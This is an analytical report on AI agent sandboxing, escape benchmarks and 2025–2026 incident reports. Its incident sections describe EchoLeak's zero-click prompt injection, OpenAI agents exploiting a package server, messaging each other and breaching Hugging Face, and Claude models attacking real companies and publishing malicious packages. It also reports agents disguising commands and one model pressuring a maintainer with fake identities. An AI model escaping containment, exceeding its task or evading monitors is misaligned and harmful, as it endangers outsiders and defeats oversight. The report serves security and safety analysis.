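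Established software can fail too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that on its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, models often broke out of containers with common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios and every breakout used an already disclosed flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a more worrying result from the security company Trail of Bits. After testing OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber, the company's researcher concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because it gives the agent too many features to attack. A virtual machine may well be enough for a weaker agent, so a sandbox analysis needs an attacker profile, as Phillips and Swiler's network graphs did.

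Several failures involve the network connection. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product. The flaw let data out to destinations not on the allowlist. The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounted how agents in OpenAI's test infrastructure got out through unknown flaws in a package server, a commercial product that was their only permitted network connection. Together with Anthropic's proxy and the expired domain on Salesforce's list, these cases suggest that a sandbox's weakest point is more likely to be its permitted network connection than its custom code. That connection has to let some traffic through, whereas a sandbox can close most other openings completely.

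Anthropic's advice still makes sense for the boundary itself, since a company that wrote its own virtual machine software would probably do worse. But no established product can decide which folders, domains and credentials the agent can use. People have to make those decisions, which deserve at least as much testing as the software that enforces them.

### What agents do when a sandbox is weak

The risk from a sandbox flaw also depends on whether the agent will exploit it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested this at Anthropic by giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. They placed something that would help with the task outside each sandbox, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The prompts never gave the model permission to leave the sandbox, though some added pressure, such as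 a deadline.

The test combined 26 weakened sandboxes with different tasks and prompts to make more than 1,700 scenarios. All of them ran inside a second, hardened sandbox, so a model that escaped the first could not affect real systems. The test covered six Claude models, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

The researchers counted separately how often a model reached outside the sandbox and how often it went on to "misaligned use", meaning it used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The four newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a second test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1%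 of the time, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*.

A model reaching outside its sandbox matters even if it doesn't then use that access in a misaligned way. It may read private data or hostile text there, and either one opens further paths in the attack graph.

O’Rahilly and Kaviani also tested ways to make the models stay inside:

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
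|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | A change of at most 6 percentage points |
| Removing text that gave the model broad authority or told it to search thoroughly | 23–26 points lower in five of the six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting a weakness | 7–33 points lower |
| Naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules | 68–96% lower |
| Combining the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | Down to 0–3.7% of scenarios |

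One of the six rules told the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not received. With the rules in place, the four newest models reached outside in at most about 2% of scenarios. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Auto mode also appears to be effective by itself. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that it blocked 96–100% of the cases of misaligned use when Anthropic replayed them.

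The large effect of plain rules suggests that many models crossed the boundary because nobody had told them where it was. An operator can add such rules in a few minutes and has little reason not to. Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any technical barrier, because all of its sandboxes had deliberate flaws and the researchers did not compare the rules with a sound sandbox. Anthropic said that the measures don't replace configuring and repairing the sandbox, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. A rule in the prompt makes a step less likely but leaves the edge in the graph, and an outsider may write text that persuades the model to ignore the rule.

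The rates don't predict how often agents leave sandboxes in ordinary use, because most tasks have no bait outside the sandbox and most sandboxes have no deliberately added flaws. The scenarios also share 26 sandboxes, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number.

### Whether the models recognised the test

The newest models may have behaved better in Siren partly because they suspected a test. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The increase looks too small to explain a fall in misaligned use from 12.7% to under 2%, but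 the comparison is rough because the audit and Siren used different scenarios.

In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

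In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised its score, and telling it the wrong objective lowered it. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Siren's rates could therefore be too high or too low, and the only way to find out is to compare them with records of real use.

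### The dispute over whether sandboxing is enough

Green discussed the question in September 2026, mostly by assessing other people's arguments. His main reason for doubt is that agents can influence each other without breaking out of their sandboxes. In the OpenAI case, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, which changed the recipients' behavior. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Green argued that email, Slack and shared documents could carry instructions between personal assistants in the same way. Hostile text could then spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. OpenAI has shown that models will pass such text on, although Green knew of no case outside tests.

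A graph of only one of those agents would show a sound sandbox and no path to the others. The analyst sees the path only by graphing all the agents together with the store they share. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL, which protected each agent in a team but not the messages between them.

A program outside the sandbox can also complete an attack. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by Pillar Security in which a sandboxed agent wrote a file in its workspace, as it was allowed to do, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on the file. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing certain files even inside the workspace, presumably to prevent this. This can protect only the files that the sandbox's developers know other programs will act on.

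Another objection is that a sandbox does not prevent misuse of the actions it permits. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. Stricter isolation would not have helped, because the agent had to call the reservation service to do its job. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a particular person, action and resource, and letting permissions only shrink as one agent passes work to another. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

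Defenders of sandboxing can reply that most of the known failures came from badly built or configured sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on an automated search through recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the search found no model that had broken the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did exploit configuration mistakes, but without compromising any outside system. Whiteley (2026) likewise argued in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is telling good sandboxes from bad ones.

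Anthropic's search is encouraging but not conclusive, because the company was checking its own work and an earlier search had missed one of four incidents in misconfigured test environments, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges. In addition to isolation, the company has added a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

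A better argument for sandboxes is that the alternatives depend on the judgment of the model or its user. An expert interviewed in Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) concluded from the year's incidents that even the leading companies can't guarantee a model's alignment in every situation. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the employee gave Claude the hostile prompt, and Claude sent the credentials away in 24 of 25 runs. A boundary that kept the credentials out of reach would have protected them in all 25, whether or not Claude or the employee recognized the prompt as hostile.

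A defender could similarly answer Green by treating the shared store as a gap in the sandboxes and closing it. This is a good answer for agents in a test laboratory, which can often do without a shared store, but a personal assistant needs email. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much isolation a useful agent can tolerate than about how well isolation works. A sandbox with no permitted way out is a cut set for every leak, provided that its software is not compromised and no outside program acts on its contents. Once the user connects a mailbox, the sandbox only limits which paths remain, and designs such as CaMeL or narrower permissions have to deal with those paths.

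### What isolation costs

Of Anthropic's three designs, the server container is the safest for the user's computer, but it is less useful than Cowork because it can't work on the user's files and keeps nothing for the next session. Cowork can work on the user's files and keep files between sessions, but code that goes wrong there can damage everything in the shared folder. Anthropic reduces this risk by letting the user share a folder for reading only, or for reading and writing without deleting. Keeping files between sessions also leaves Cowork open to poisoned memory.

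Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run security software on each computer to detect suspicious activity. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that the virtual machine used to contain Claude also blocked this software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may also not reveal a leak, because if hostile text leads the agent to send data through a permitted route, they show only a successful, authorised call. For this reason, Anthropic prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it.

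## Incident reports from deployed and tested agents

Anthropic deliberately put flaws in the sandboxes in Siren. In four public cases from 2025 and 2026, boundaries failed without anyone arranging it. One of these, EchoLeak, was a flaw in a product already in use. The other three happened while two AI companies and a government institute were testing how well models can hack.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the three test incidents involved different failures, though news coverage has often treated them as one problem. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's had internet access by accident, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had granted it on purpose. The responses differ too, since a software flaw needs to be repaired, a configuration needs to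 be checked for mistakes, and deliberate access requires a decision about whether the agent should have it.

A model can also exceed its task, which means using its access in a way the task doesn't allow, without an outsider telling it to. This can happen alongside any of the other failures:

| Case | How the path opened | Did the model exceed its task? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Software flaw | No, it followed an outsider's text | Normal |
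| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Software flaws, including some in a permitted network service | Yes | Reduced |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Mistaken configuration | Yes, according to Anthropic's later analysis | Reduced |
| AISI's test | Access granted on purpose | Yes | Reduced |

In all four cases, any judgment about whether an attack graph drawn beforehand would have contained the failed edge is made in hindsight, and an edge is much easier to find once somebody has used it.

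### EchoLeak

EchoLeak allowed an outsider to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's mail and documents, by sending a single email. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Copilot could read the outsider's email and the company's internal data in the same context, so Microsoft relied on filters to stop the email from exposing the data. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences in turn, including a classifier for injected instructions and a filter for links.

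Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings in June. Customers had nothing to install because the fix was on Microsoft's servers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously.

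EchoLeak is the most informative of the four cases about ordinary deployments because Copilot was running with its normal safeguards. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the default settings left users open to the attack. Like the device demonstrations, however, EchoLeak shows only that the attack path existed.

In hindsight, a graph would probably have contained this path. Reading incoming mail and reading internal data were both part of Copilot's job, so only the edge that carried data out was in doubt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products, in which the assistant hides private data in a web address. An analyst who knew of those cases would have drawn the edge, but would then have deleted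 it if they treated Microsoft's filters as complete barriers, as ATAG treats guardrails.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident began without an attacker, while OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym in July 2026. In each task, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for other ways to pass. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

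Each agent had a command line in an isolated container with no direct internet access. It could install software packages through Artifactory, a commercial package server that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could download packages from the internet. OpenAI assumed that the agents could use the server only to get packages, and that agents working on separate tasks couldn't communicate.

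Both assumptions were wrong. Agents left each other messages on the server, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it send internet requests for them. Once online, they found leaked credentials for accounts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used other unknown flaws to break into its systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

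OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change released to users. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

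Investigators have given different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. The agents believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

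OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory; OpenAI rebuilds it and blocks the known vulnerable routes |
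| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, discloses it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment and locked away the main model. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. These machines have no direct or indirect internet access, except through a restricted service for workflows that need it. OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would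 have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

A graph drawn before the tests should have contained the route to the internet. The agents needed access to Artifactory, and Artifactory needed access to the internet, so MulVAL's method of adding hypothetical flaws would have shown that a single flaw in Artifactory could connect the sandbox to the outside world. An analyst who graphed each agent separately could have missed the message board. OpenAI could not have graphed the route through Hugging Face's systems, because it depended on flaws that Hugging Face itself didn't know about.

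By July OpenAI also had direct evidence of the first two edges. It had fixed the flaws the agents used but left the Artifactory server connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. Agents found another way through less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. Removing Artifactory later cut the connection, so another flaw in the server would no longer open that path.

### Anthropic's evaluations

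OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model was trying to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network built by the testing firm Irregular.

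The prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could search. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Claude didn't have to break any barrier to get out. Each of the three models then caused a different kind of harm:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's later account adds that it deleted records.
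- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get into more of its systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

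The earliest of these runs was in April, and nobody noticed any of this activity when it happened. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had detected it. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review found the first suspicious runs. It now monitors tests more closely, and outside partners must meet security requirements before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

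In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It changed this assessment in September, after its researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did little to change Mythos 5's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

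The September update also disclosed the fourth incident, which the first review had missed. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that passed a filter, so the search could have missed something.

All four incidents came from tests that Irregular had built. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that OpenAI disclosed the same mistake by Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four separate model failures. This explains how the attack path became available, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was a real company.

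A graph drawn from the machines' actual settings would have included the failed edge, but one drawn from the test's documentation would have omitted it, because everyone involved believed that the network was closed. Trying to open an outside website from the test machines would have revealed the problem without a graph. MulVAL had a similar problem with incomplete facts in Sommestad and Sandström's test.

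### AISI's test

AISI intentionally gave agents internet access in its test, which compared two simulated networks by having seven models try to hack into them over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it allowed this access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent escaped or tried to.

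AISI had assumed that the models would use the internet only for the exercise. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that earlier models needed to be told. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, mainly because people were careful: the maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm.

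The activity began on 25 July 2026. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed for the tests. It is now adding this, along with tighter network controls and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It has also scanned around 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that by October, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

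Faulty instructions explain part of the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A defender therefore can't rely on a model to stop just because it has enough information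 to recognise the harm.

Any graph of this test would have included the edge to the internet, since AISI had provided that access. Whether the graph would have revealed the danger depends on which harmful result the analyst chose. An analyst looking for ways to reach AISI's other systems would have found every path blocked by the virtual machines, but one looking for ways to harm a stranger would have found a path with no technical barrier. AISI knew about this kind of risk and had accepted it for earlier models, but it says it didn't review that decision quickly enough as models improved.

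### What reduced safeguards mean for ordinary use

All three test incidents happened with safeguards reduced so that the testers could measure everything the models could do. The models were also carrying out hacking tasks, which most users never assign. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, was more concerned that models from several developers had repeatedly chosen routes nobody had authorised.

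The companies have estimated how much their usual safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production harness and instructions made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported, and auto mode would have blocked two of them.

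These results are good evidence that the incident rates would be much lower in ordinary products, but weaker evidence that such incidents wouldn't occur at all, because both companies were testing safeguards against attacks they already knew about. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

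AISI says the configurations it tested aren't commercially available. But iTnews points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5, without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, to invited organisations for defensive security work. The test results may therefore apply more to those organisations than to the general public.

The network failures are relevant to more deployments than the attack rates. A company that gives an office assistant a shared package server or a badly configured network creates the same edges in the attack graph as the testers did, whatever classifiers it uses.

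### Limits of the case reports

The organisations involved wrote most of these accounts, and they had reasons to present themselves well. Outside review helps, but METR's review of the Hugging Face incident was limited in scope. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on 7–13 July, so they didn't cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's response. They accepted no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

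OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when deciding how to draft the report.

The records were hard to use. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also found that the agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had disguised some of their commands. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both findings can be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones METR read, but neither organisation had confirmed the other's account before publication.

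Early reports also changed. In July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its full technical report a month later. Dubach records that Hugging Face corrected the reported length of the attack and its description of the datasets. Anthropic took less than six weeks to revise its view of why its models had attacked real companies. Anyone who builds an attack graph from such a report should check for a later version.

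The public cases are also a selective sample, because somebody had to notice each failure and decide to disclose it. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents getting forbidden internet access, but the public learned of this only after the July attack. Organisations seldom publish cases in which a boundary held. One exception is AISI's report of a model's attempt that did no damage but could have succeeded if the institute's infrastructure had been less secure.

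Most of the reports give no useful count of uneventful runs, and EchoLeak has no such figure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, and about 1,200 used the message board, but many of them joined after finding messages from others, so those cases aren't independent. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. However, the 141,006 include every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them actually had a connection.

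AISI's count is the clearest because all its runs had internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. These rates are still rough because some runs had faulty prompts, some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and the other five models had only about nine runs each.
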